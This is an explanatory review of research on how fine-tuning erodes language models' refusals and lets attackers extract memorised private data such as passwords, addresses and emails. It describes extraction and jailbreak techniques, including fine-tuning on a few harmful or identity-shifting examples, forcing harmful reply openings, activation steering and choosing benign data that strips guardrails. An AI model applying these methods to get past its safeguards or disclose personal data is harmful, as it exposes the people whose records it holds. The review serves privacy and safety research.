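# Extracting private data from fine-tuned language models whose safety training has weakened

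## What a fine-tuned model holds and what normally keeps it private

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so companies more often fine-tune a finished one, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own so that it writes in their house style or handles their subject matter. Fine-tuning can weaken privacy in two ways. Records in the new dataset can leave traces in the weights that an outsider later extracts. The extra training can also erode the refusals that the original developer trained into the model, so that intrusive requests it used to refuse start to work. Both can happen to the same model at once, and they are hard to tell apart.

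A retailer might fine-tune a model on several years of support tickets and use it as a chatbot on its website. The tickets contain customers' questions and the replies, including names, addresses, order numbers and the occasional password that a customer typed in without being asked. An outsider could use the chatbot to try to extract another customer's details.

*Leaking LoRa* (Marinelli and Eckhoff, 2025) tests a small version of this case. The researchers mixed 200 lines containing passwords into a customer-support dataset, fine-tuned Facebook's OPT model (1.3 billion weights) on the mixture, and prompted it to complete the kind of sentence in which the passwords had appeared. They recovered 37 of the 200. That result doesn't predict what a real deployment would leak. The passwords came from the top of a well-known list of common ones, so a model might produce some of them anyway, and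 the researchers ran 200 passes over the data to make the model overfit. The experiment shows that prompts can extract secrets learned in fine-tuning, but it doesn't show anything about weakened refusals, because OPT had no safety training.

Firms do the same thing commercially. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, from March 2026, says the company's support agent resolves almost two million customer issues a week. It also says that nearly all of the agent's English chat and email conversations now run on a model Intercom trained on its own data. VentureBeat reported that Intercom started from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and trained it on years of customer-service data.

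### From raw text to a company's model

The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, billions to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The weights come to store grammar, facts and some verbatim text, as well as some private details. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) mentions email addresses, names and credit card numbers that got into pretraining data by accident.

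A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it on sample conversations and on human judgments of its answers. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how this stage can give the model a chat persona and teach it to abstain from certain requests. Teaching a model to refuse is called safety training. A model that has gone through it is called aligned, and the resulting refusals and restraint are its guardrails. Guardrails are a tendency spread through the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Later training can therefore disturb them without changing an external filter, which is separate software that inspects what goes into or comes out of the model.

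Then comes the company's own fine-tuning. In the usual form, supervised fine-tuning, the company supplies what OpenAI calls "examples of correct responses to prompts". Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

L(θ) = −log f_θ(r | c, i)

where θ stands for the weights, i for the customer's request, c for the context (earlier turns of the conversation, say) and r for the desired response. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the exact words of r. If a support agent's reply repeated a customer's date of birth, that date is among the words whose probability the training raises. A detail that occurs only in the customer's message sits on the other side of the bar, and this formula does not train the model to produce it, though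 a firm that trains on whole transcripts loses that distinction. Nothing in the formula refers to the earlier refusals either. When a change in the weights improves the responses and happens to weaken a refusal, the loss does not register the damage.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper alternative, and *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes workflows of this kind as common in industry. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B and A, so that the layer ends up computing with

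W′ = W + s·BA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. One of the two starts at random values and the other at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the firm trains about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. That is still room enough for secrets, since Marinelli and Eckhoff's 37 passwords got in by this route. It also means that the pretrained weights survive untouched underneath, with whatever text they hold. The weights behind the original guardrails survive too, but the added product BA can override their effect.

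Fine-tuning often changes more than the model's owner intended. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved the targeted tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. The company now takes an open-weight model, continues pretraining it on company data and adds several further stages. All of this counts as fine-tuning here because it trains an already trained model on a smaller body of data. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

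### Where the private data sits

"Business data" means something different depending on where in the system it is.

The private information in pretraining data is whatever a firm or its staff accidentally exposed on the public internet. Marinelli and Eckhoff cite GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that could reproduce access keys that careless developers had left in public code. The people affected may have no connection with the company that later fine-tunes the model, and that company usually cannot look them up because developers of leading models keep their pretraining data secret. Because of this secrecy, researchers often cannot confirm that an apparently leaked string was in the data, which is one reason so many experiments plant known records by fine-tuning.

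A firm fine-tunes a model on its own material, such as tickets, chat logs or notes of medical and legal consultations. Some of this is personal data, meaning information that identifies a person or is tied to one. Furukawa and Oprea separate direct identifiers, such as a passport number, from indirect ones, such as date and place of birth, which may identify someone only in combination. The dataset as a whole can also be a trade asset. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) considers an attacker who extracts the training examples and trains a competing model on them to copy the original's abilities. The usual protection is to remove identifying details before training. Intercom, for example, tells its customers that it removes direct and indirect identifiers of people, along with company names and addresses.

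The rest is information that the model receives while in use: the deployer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, stored memories of earlier conversations, documents fetched by a search step, and the results of tools such as an order lookup. OpenAI's *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in 30 days*, a customer story from November 2026, describes support agents that a company gives tools and procedures so that they can carry out a solution as well as explain it. Business data here means live account records and internal policies. None of it needs to be in the weights, and when a model passes it to the wrong person, the failure is contextual disclosure. Access controls should provide most of the protection by keeping each customer's record out of other customers' sessions. When a model does hold something that the user should not see, privacy depends a good deal on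 the model withholding it.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) make a similar distinction in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They list leakage of training data separately from leakage of users' inputs, application information and internal data. The main attack they give for the last three is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in a message or document that the system reads.

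Data also moves between these places. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume a system that is periodically fine-tuned on data from its own operation, and Furukawa and Oprea assume a company that trains on the chats it collects from users. A birth date that a user types into a chat is run-time data at first but may be in the weights a few months later. In the retailer's case, an outsider who obtains an address cannot tell from the reply whether it came from the weights or the order database, and neither can an outside auditor.

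Firms could keep records out of the weights by leaving them in documents and retrieving them when needed, but retrieval alone is not always enough. Lorica cites the software company C3 AI, where a model using only retrieval passed just 11 percent of an internal coding test because it had never learned how the company's own system worked.

### Memorisation, extraction and what a refusal does

Memorisation is the storing of particular training text in a model's weights, whether or not anyone can get the model to output it. Extraction is getting a model to output what it memorised. Researchers cannot read text directly from the weights, so in practice they define memorisation in terms of extraction. Nasr and colleagues call a training string *extractably* memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. A string is *discoverably*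 memorised if the model produces it when given the text that preceded it in training. The difference matters when comparing figures, because a real attacker seldom has that preceding text. Earlier work using the discoverable test, with about 50 tokens of preceding text, estimated that many models had memorised roughly one percent of their training data.

Both definitions require verbatim output, and Nasr and colleagues counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, also covers measures that accept near-copies and others that estimate how likely a string is to appear at least once in a given number of attempts. Even these measures are incomplete for personal data, because a detail such as a phone number is short and what matters is whose it is. Furukawa and Oprea therefore distinguish untargeted attacks, which collect any personal detail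 the model will produce, from targeted ones, which start from a named person and succeed only if the detail belongs to that person. Even a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can work out an email address from the name alone if the address follows a company's usual pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues warn in *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) that such cues can help a model reconstruct details it hasn't stored.

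Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse requests that resemble those in the safety training examples. It does not erase stored text. The associations that would complete a half-finished record can remain largely as they were, and an input that does not look like a request for private data may still trigger them. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that an aligned chatbot that had seemed almost free of memorised text produced plenty of it once they pushed it out of its chat style. A model's silence about a detail is weak evidence of whether the detail is still stored. Li and colleagues call details "hidden" when a model has largely stopped producing them, but they insist that the word describes only behaviour, and that the detail may be gone, intact or somewhere in between.

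Experiments in this area report two different quantities. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The leakage rate is the share of test queries on which it reveals protected information, as each study defines it. Attack success can rise without a rise in leakage. For example, a model that no longer refuses harmful requests may agree to supply a customer's address but make one up because it never memorised the real one.

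### What the attacker can reach

The outsider attacking the retailer's model has **chat access only**, so they can send it text and read its replies. They can write adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make the model disclose or do something it would normally refuse to, and try a great many of them.

Some programming interfaces also return **token probabilities**, the model's numerical preference for each possible next token. An attacker can then score a whole guess C after an opening text S by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

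ℓ(C | S) = Σ log P(c_t | S, c_<t)

Furukawa and Oprea use this access to compare a birth date's probability after a person's name with its probability after a neutral opening that names nobody. A common date is probable in both cases, while a memorised one is unusually probable only after the name. They call this level of access standard in earlier research on extracting personal data. A website's chat window gives less access, so their results do not apply directly to the retailer's outsider. The attacker's prior knowledge varies separately from access. In their experiments, it ranges from the name alone to the full training record with the personal data blacked out.

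With a **fine-tuning interface**, the attacker uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them without handing over the weights. Kiribuchi and colleagues say an attacker can use this to reverse the model's safety training or to reactivate sensitive information that the model had stopped producing. Li and colleagues, who assume the attacker also sees token probabilities, recovered 6 to 21 percentage points more of the private associations they tested than they did from the same models before the extra training. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers from 6 January 2027, although models already fine-tuned will run until their base models retire. Meanwhile, fine-tuning services for open-weight models are growing. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker*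 (2026) describes a service that fine-tunes models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights and whose users include enterprises training custom models.

An attacker with the **full weights** can do all of this without a provider watching, and can leave out any external filter. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack its pretraining data this way. But the retailer's fine-tuned version normally stays on a server that the retailer controls, so the attacker would need to steal the weights, get them from an insider or find a careless upload. The weights alone don't give access to the order database.

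### Weakening by accident and on purpose

Guardrails can weaken because someone deliberately removes them or as a side effect of fine-tuning for another purpose. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments on both, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Ten openly harmful training examples, costing under 20 cents on OpenAI's service, were enough to make the models answer most harmful requests. A set of 10 to 100 examples that contained nothing harmful and only pushed the model towards compliance had the same effect, and content moderation tools did not flag them. Fine-tuning on popular, benign datasets also weakened safety, though less. Both models are long superseded and the exact figures are specific to them, but the distinction between deliberate and accidental weakening is still a useful way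 to divide the subject.

Deliberate and accidental weakening of guardrails differ in their privacy risk because they happen to different copies of a model. An attacker who fine-tunes on purpose usually works on the shared base model. That copy holds pretraining data but was never trained on the retailer's tickets, so removing its guardrails doesn't help the attacker get the retailer's customer data. When the retailer weakens guardrails by accident, it does so in the one copy that was trained on the tickets and is connected to the order system. An outsider needs no special access to that copy because it answers anyone who opens the chat window.

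## Separating weaker refusals from other causes of leakage

When a fine-tuned model gives away more private data than the original did, the cause may be weaker refusals, newly memorised records or both. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model a format, such as short factual answers, that brings out text it memorised in pretraining but rarely produced as a chatbot. A study that only compares leakage before and after fine-tuning measures the combined effect of these causes.

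### A simple accounting

The expected number of leaked records is a product:

L = N × m × d

where N is the number of private records an attacker asks about, m is the share of them that the model can reproduce, and d is the share of those that it discloses when asked. Weaker refusals raise d. New memorisation raises m, and so does a format that revives old memories. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

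| Case | Records | Reproducible | Disclosed when asked | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2 |
| Only disclosure rises | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 16 |
| Only reproducibility rises | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Both rise | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 80 |

Weaker refusals alone add 14 leaks and better recall alone adds 8, but the two together add 78. No single way of dividing the 78 between the two causes is correct, so it is safer to report that disclosure rose eightfold and recall rose fivefold.

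The formula is exact if researchers measure d on the records that the model can reproduce. They seldom know which records those are, so they measure the refusal rate on requests in general and assume that it also holds for the reproducible records, which treats m and d as independent. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate of leakage can be too low or too high. Details of public figures recur across the web, which makes them easier to memorise, and a model may also be more likely to disclose them. If the model in the top row disclosed half of its 20 reproducible records, 10 would leak instead of 2, even though it might still answer only 10 percent of all 1,000 requests. If most of what the model had memorised was card numbers, and safety training had concentrated on those, the estimate would be too high.

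Both shares also depend on the prompt. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model with six billion weights the openings of passages from its training data. It completed 33 percent of the passages word for word when given 50 tokens and 65 percent when given 450, on a sample that favoured frequently repeated text. A long excerpt also looks less like a request for someone's private data, so the model may refuse less often. A figure for m is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt and the number of attempts used to measure it.

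### An experiment that isolates guardrail loss

Researchers would need a model that already holds known secrets. They could plant made-up private records in its training data and give it safety training afterwards, because planting records in an already aligned model might itself weaken its refusals. They would then fine-tune a copy on harmless, unrelated data, and make a version of both the original and the copy with restored refusals. They would send all four models the same plain and adversarial requests for the planted records and for control records that none of the models had trained on.

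If a fine-tuned model leaks more than the original only because its refusals weakened, restoring those refusals should bring leakage back to about the original level. If leakage stays higher after the repair, recall has improved. This interpretation assumes that the repair returns refusals to their original level. A repair that made the model stricter than the original would hide an improvement in recall, because few records would get out either way. The original model therefore needs the repair too. If both repaired models refuse equally often, a remaining difference in leakage points to recall.

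Harmless data is suitable for the fine-tuning step because it often weakens refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), 84 of 138 fine-tunes on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. The other 54 would make a useful comparison group because they were also trained on harmless data but kept more of their refusals.

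Recent repair methods could supply the restored versions. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compute a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They edit the fine-tuned model's weights so that a layer's output h becomes

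h′ = h + βr, with β = α rᵀΠh

where r is the original model's refusal direction, α is a fixed strength and Π picks out the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. The edit pushes towards refusal mainly when a prompt looks harmful. It involves no further training, although it does alter weights that may also hold memorised text.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to the model without changing the model's weights. The network uses the model's internal activity to score each prompt, and triggers a refusal if it scores the prompt as harmful. The rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31 percent to below 1 percent, while accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 1 percent on average. The result may be stricter than the original guardrails, which is the problem the fourth model is meant to detect. Both teams measured refusals of harmful requests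 in general, so researchers would still have to check that a repair covers requests for personal data.

The experiment needs adversarial prompts because plain requests alone can miss the edit's effect. One of the models that Chhabra and colleagues repaired, which had been fine-tuned on medical text, refused every plain harmful request both before and after a simpler variant of the edit. But an automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded in 31 percent of cases before the edit and 4 percent after it.

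Researchers can also weaken refusals without further training. Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* and reached disclosure rates of at least 80 percent, though only some of the responses contained real personal information.

### The closest existing test

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, ran part of this design. They trained three aligned models on 1,052 short factual questions, none containing email addresses, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Before and after this training, they asked each model for 200 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of workplace email. They had excluded addresses that followed an obvious pattern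 from the person's name. They also included 100 invented addresses as decoys, and recall of these stayed at zero.

| Model | Refusal rate | Growth in share answered | Real addresses recalled | Growth in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.3% → 81.2% | 1.4 times | 0.5% → 5.0% | 10 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.9% → 7.3% | 1.1 times | 5.0% → 13.5% | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.8% → 8.8% | none | 15.5% → 37.0% | 2.4 times |

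If weaker refusals were the only cause, recall should have grown by roughly the same factor as the share of requests answered. Recall grew far more, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 the refusal rate did not change. Most of the rise seems to have come from m, even though there were no new private records to memorise.

The measure of refusals is crude. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A model that dodged the question by offering a general company address would count as having answered, so if it dodged less after fine-tuning, its recall would appear to improve. The training questions were also somewhat related to the test. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe them as free of personal information, but their own example asks for a named person's birthday, so the models practised supplying personal facts about people. They also reported each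 model at its best point in training, which somewhat exaggerates the increase, and they had no version of the models with refusals restored.

### Planted secrets and control records

Researchers call a planted secret a canary. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a widely used way to score one. They inserted a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" into the training data. Then they ranked it against every other number that could have filled the gap, by the probability that the trained model gave to each. The score, called exposure, is

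exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. A nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so a top-ranked secret scores about 30. One that the model hasn't memorised typically scores about 1. Exposure is useful here because the researcher reads the probabilities directly and doesn't need the model to comply with a request. It can help to track recall while refusals change, though safety training may shift the probabilities as well. A high score does not mean that a chat user would see the secret. In the 2018 experiment the planted number ranked first, yet the most probable digit after the opening words was 0, not 2.

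How a secret appears in training can matter more than how often. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on banking queries with planted four-digit codes. When the customer's message showed the code and the reply repeated it, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When the message hid the code, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The model trained on visible codes had learned to copy from the message, and when the researchers swapped in a different code, it repeated that one every time. This qualifies the earlier example of a support agent who repeats a customer's date of birth, because if the customer had just typed the date, training may teach the model to copy dates more than to remember that one.

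Leakage also depends on when the planted secrets appear in training and which other secrets are planted. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), secrets that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they appeared early in training and 13.29 if they appeared late. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added codes that appeared more often, the exposure of codes that appeared four times rose from 3.36 to the maximum. A before-and-after experiment has to hold these factors fixed, and its result won't transfer directly to real customer records. Harmless fine-tuning also adds more training after the planted secrets, which could reduce recall and hide part of the effect of weaker refusals.

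Control records show how much the same procedure appears to recover when there is nothing to recover. Ideally, they come from the same source as the canaries. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes a set-up in which researchers draw from one pool of possible records, plant some as canaries and withhold the rest as controls. The Enron decoys did not meet this standard because they contained arbitrary numbers, which probably made them harder to guess than the real addresses.

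With real text, researchers must also check that the training data contains no near-copies of the controls. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) finds that two earlier studies skipped this check. Researchers who can't withhold any data can instead test a different model that wasn't trained on it. Carlini and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2, which completed about 6 percent of the test passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A similarly sized model trained on the dataset completed 40 percent.

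The cause of leakage is also harder to identify when the fine-tuning data comes from a public archive. The Enron emails, for example, may already have been in a model's pretraining data, so fine-tuning on them may only make text it had already memorized easier to extract. Furukawa and Oprea used invented personal details to avoid this problem.

### Guesses, leading prompts and the 50-token minimum

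Without controls, it is easy to mistake a good guess for a leak. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each email address or phone number was already in the prompt. For the largest model tested, the overlap averaged 0.90 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the email addresses it completed correctly and 0.50 for those it missed. Some of the phone numbers it completed correctly came straight after a fax number that differed by a digit or two. With strong enough cues, the model also reconstructed details that were not in its training data. On prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to near zero.

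Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the privacy risk. Their criticism of the earlier tests is fair, but their conclusion is too broad to apply to language models in general, because they tested models with at most 13 billion weights and did not study fine-tuning. Zhang and Mireshghallah recovered addresses from much larger models after removing the obvious guesses.

For longer text, researchers guard against coincidence by requiring a long match, usually at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose this minimum after checking news articles newer than the largest training datasets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. Chance matches quickly become rare in longer passages because each added word multiplies the possible continuations. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about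 memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) cites this standard in a dispute over book extraction, where the contested measure counted matches of only five words.

A long match is not evidence of memorisation when the prompt supplies the text, because a chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not it memorised it in training. Phone numbers and birth dates are too short for a 50-token rule, so tests for leaked personal data need control records. A random canary can be short and still be convincing evidence, because a blind guess at a nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

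### Counting the leaks

Relative increases can mislead when the starting figure is small. Qwen3-8B's tenfold rise in the Enron test was from 1 address to 10 out of 200. DeepSeek-V3.1's 2.4-fold rise was from 31 to 74, which exposes many more people. If Qwen3-8B had recalled one more address at the start, its rise would have been fivefold.

Researchers who planted the secret can search the output for it. When a model might paraphrase a private detail, they usually have another language model judge whether a response leaked it. The judge in *AgentCIScope* (2026) agreed with human annotators on 92 percent of 50 tasks (95 percent confidence interval 81 to 97). In *CI-Work* (2026) the judge missed some disclosures, so the reported leakage rates are probably a little low. The judge in *PrivacyBench* (2025) matched a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations but sometimes flagged partial disclosures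 that did not meet the benchmark's definition of a leak. When leaks are rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the reported rate. For example, if a model leaks on 2 percent of queries and the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, the reported rate will be about 7 percent.

The automated judges of harmfulness that researchers use to calculate attack success rates can be much less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several of them with 6,642 human labels. Their accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack or the model under test changed how responses read. Attacks that generate many responses and keep whichever one the judge flags also look more successful than they are, because they select for the judge's false positives. Fine-tuning changes a model's style too, so a judge could make more mistakes on the fine-tuned model than on the original. Researchers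 could mistake the difference for a loss of guardrails unless people also label a sample of responses from each model.

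## How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Much of the research on this problem builds on *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues whose experiments the Stanford HAI brief summarises. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on several kinds of data, then sent each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

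### Three levels of risk

The paper distinguishes three levels of risk by how hard it is to see the danger in the training data. The danger is easiest to see in openly harmful data, harder in "identity-shifting" data, and hardest in ordinary data such as Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with answers.

| Training data | Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
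|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | about 50,000 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | about 15,000 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Each openly harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer to it. None of these requests appeared in the test, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. Training Llama-2 on ten examples took only five updates to its weights.

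The identity-shifting examples taught the model a new persona that obeys every instruction and starts its replies by agreeing. The table gives the rates after ten passes over the data. After three passes, the rate was 7.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 54.2 percent for Llama-2. The test requests addressed the model by its new persona, so the rates might be lower for a user who didn't know about it. Before fine-tuning, both models scored 0 percent with the same persona instructions.

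The retailer doesn't want to remove its chatbot's guardrails, so the effect of ordinary data matters most to it. One pass over Alpaca or Dolly raised the harmfulness rate of both models by 11 to 27 percentage points. With Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally raised the rate more. More passes over the data did not necessarily raise it further.

### Training does not reward refusing

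The loss in supervised fine-tuning doesn't measure whether the model keeps its earlier refusals, so later training won't repair a weakened one unless the dataset happens to contain refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful might work against training it to be harmless.

This explains why the damage is possible, but not why it is so common. Published experiments show that alignment loss is common and fast, and that it depends heavily on the task. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) compares this evidence with a simple model in which fine-tuning's changes overlap only by chance with the weights that refusals depend on. Under that model, the loss would be rare and gradual.

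Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe regardless of the training data. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than copies trained on the datasets' original answers. After one pass over its own Dolly answers, it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. This is expected from the loss function, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes the weights less.

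The paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions Meta and Mistral released without chat training. If the researchers used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the original Alpaca and Dolly answers may simply have taught them to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

### Refusals depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is a product:

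π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token. Safety training can bring the whole product close to zero by making h₁ very unlikely, even if the rest of the response remains likely once h₁ is in place.

The researchers tested how the first words of a reply affect whether the model complies with a harmful request. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of harmful requests. When they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The aligned version almost never complied, but it gave harmful responses 42.1 percent of the time when they started its replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

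A chat model assigns a high probability to starting an ordinary answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but answers in harmless fine-tuning datasets often omit such phrases. This mismatch produces large updates for the first few tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also disrupt the openings of refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dataset of database queries, attack success rose from 1.5 to 13.6 percent in the first ten steps and reached only 14.9 percent after more than 600.

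The same paper contains a more direct test, although the researchers ran it for another purpose. They compared training with and without warm-up, a common technique that raises the learning rate gradually, in this case over the first ten steps. After training on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations and their summaries, attack success was 3.8 percent with warm-up and 23.4 percent without it. The model summarised equally well in both cases. Large early updates therefore seem to have caused most of the accidental damage in this model. Warm-up didn't help when the model was trained on 100 openly harmful examples, which still raised attack success to 89.4 percent.

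*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense, but it cites the 2024 paper as its evidence. If refusals of intrusive requests also depend on the opening words of the reply, fine-tuning could weaken them in the same way. A model that starts to answer a request for a customer's address could then give whatever address it has memorised or has in its prompt.

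### Harmless data that acts like harmful data

Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by comparing gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. If a model takes one training step on a harmless example z, its loss on a harmful example z′ falls by approximately

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

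where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step and η is the learning rate. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when the two gradients point in the same direction. In that case, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely.

One study scored each example in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely its gradient matched those of ten harmful answers, minus how closely it matched those of refusals of the same requests. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 0 to 66.5 percent, about as much as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8 percent). With 100 random Alpaca examples, the rate was 13.0 percent. With Dolly, it was 53.3 percent for the top 100 and 8.2 percent for a random 100. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems.

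The method needed both parts of the score to work. When the researchers ranked Alpaca examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the 100 least similar did slightly more damage than the 100 most similar (53.1 against 46.6 percent), so similarity isn't the only thing that makes an example damaging.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, go further and reject conflicting gradients as the main cause. In their experiments, random examples and examples with little gradient conflict did about as much damage as those with the most. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised attack success to as much as 85.7 percent. They did some of the safety training themselves, and those guardrails may have been easier to break than Llama-2's. That would help explain why random examples did so much more damage than in the 2024 study. Selecting examples with harmful-looking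 gradients can make the damage worse, but a company can also damage its model's guardrails with data that nobody chose for its gradients.

Their own explanation concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each part of the model they compute

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to request i. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how strongly refusals react to a small change in the worst possible direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the model's last layer. The same measure for answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold. That could explain why a model's refusals can collapse while its general knowledge declines much less.

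Refusals can weaken even though the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* tests this with simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of eight original chat models and applied unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful ones. Just before the model's first output token, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others.

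The result fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly disturbs how a response begins, but a classifier can only show that information is present, not that the model uses it. Guo and colleagues traced refusal and compliance signals through the layers of a fine-tuned model and similarly found that the refusal signal still grew towards the output, but the compliance signal grew more. This may be why some defences can restore refusals with a few safety examples.

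### How much refusals weaken

The size of the effect varied across the 138 fine-tunes, most of which used LoRA and 1,600 harmless examples. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs on the seven main models, Dolly did so in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. The median rises were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually made little difference, but maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. It isn't clear whether support tickets would affect compliance more like general instructions or like a narrow task.

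Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. It complied with 34 to 59 percent after LoRA training on the three instruction datasets, and with 54 to 84 percent after full fine-tuning.

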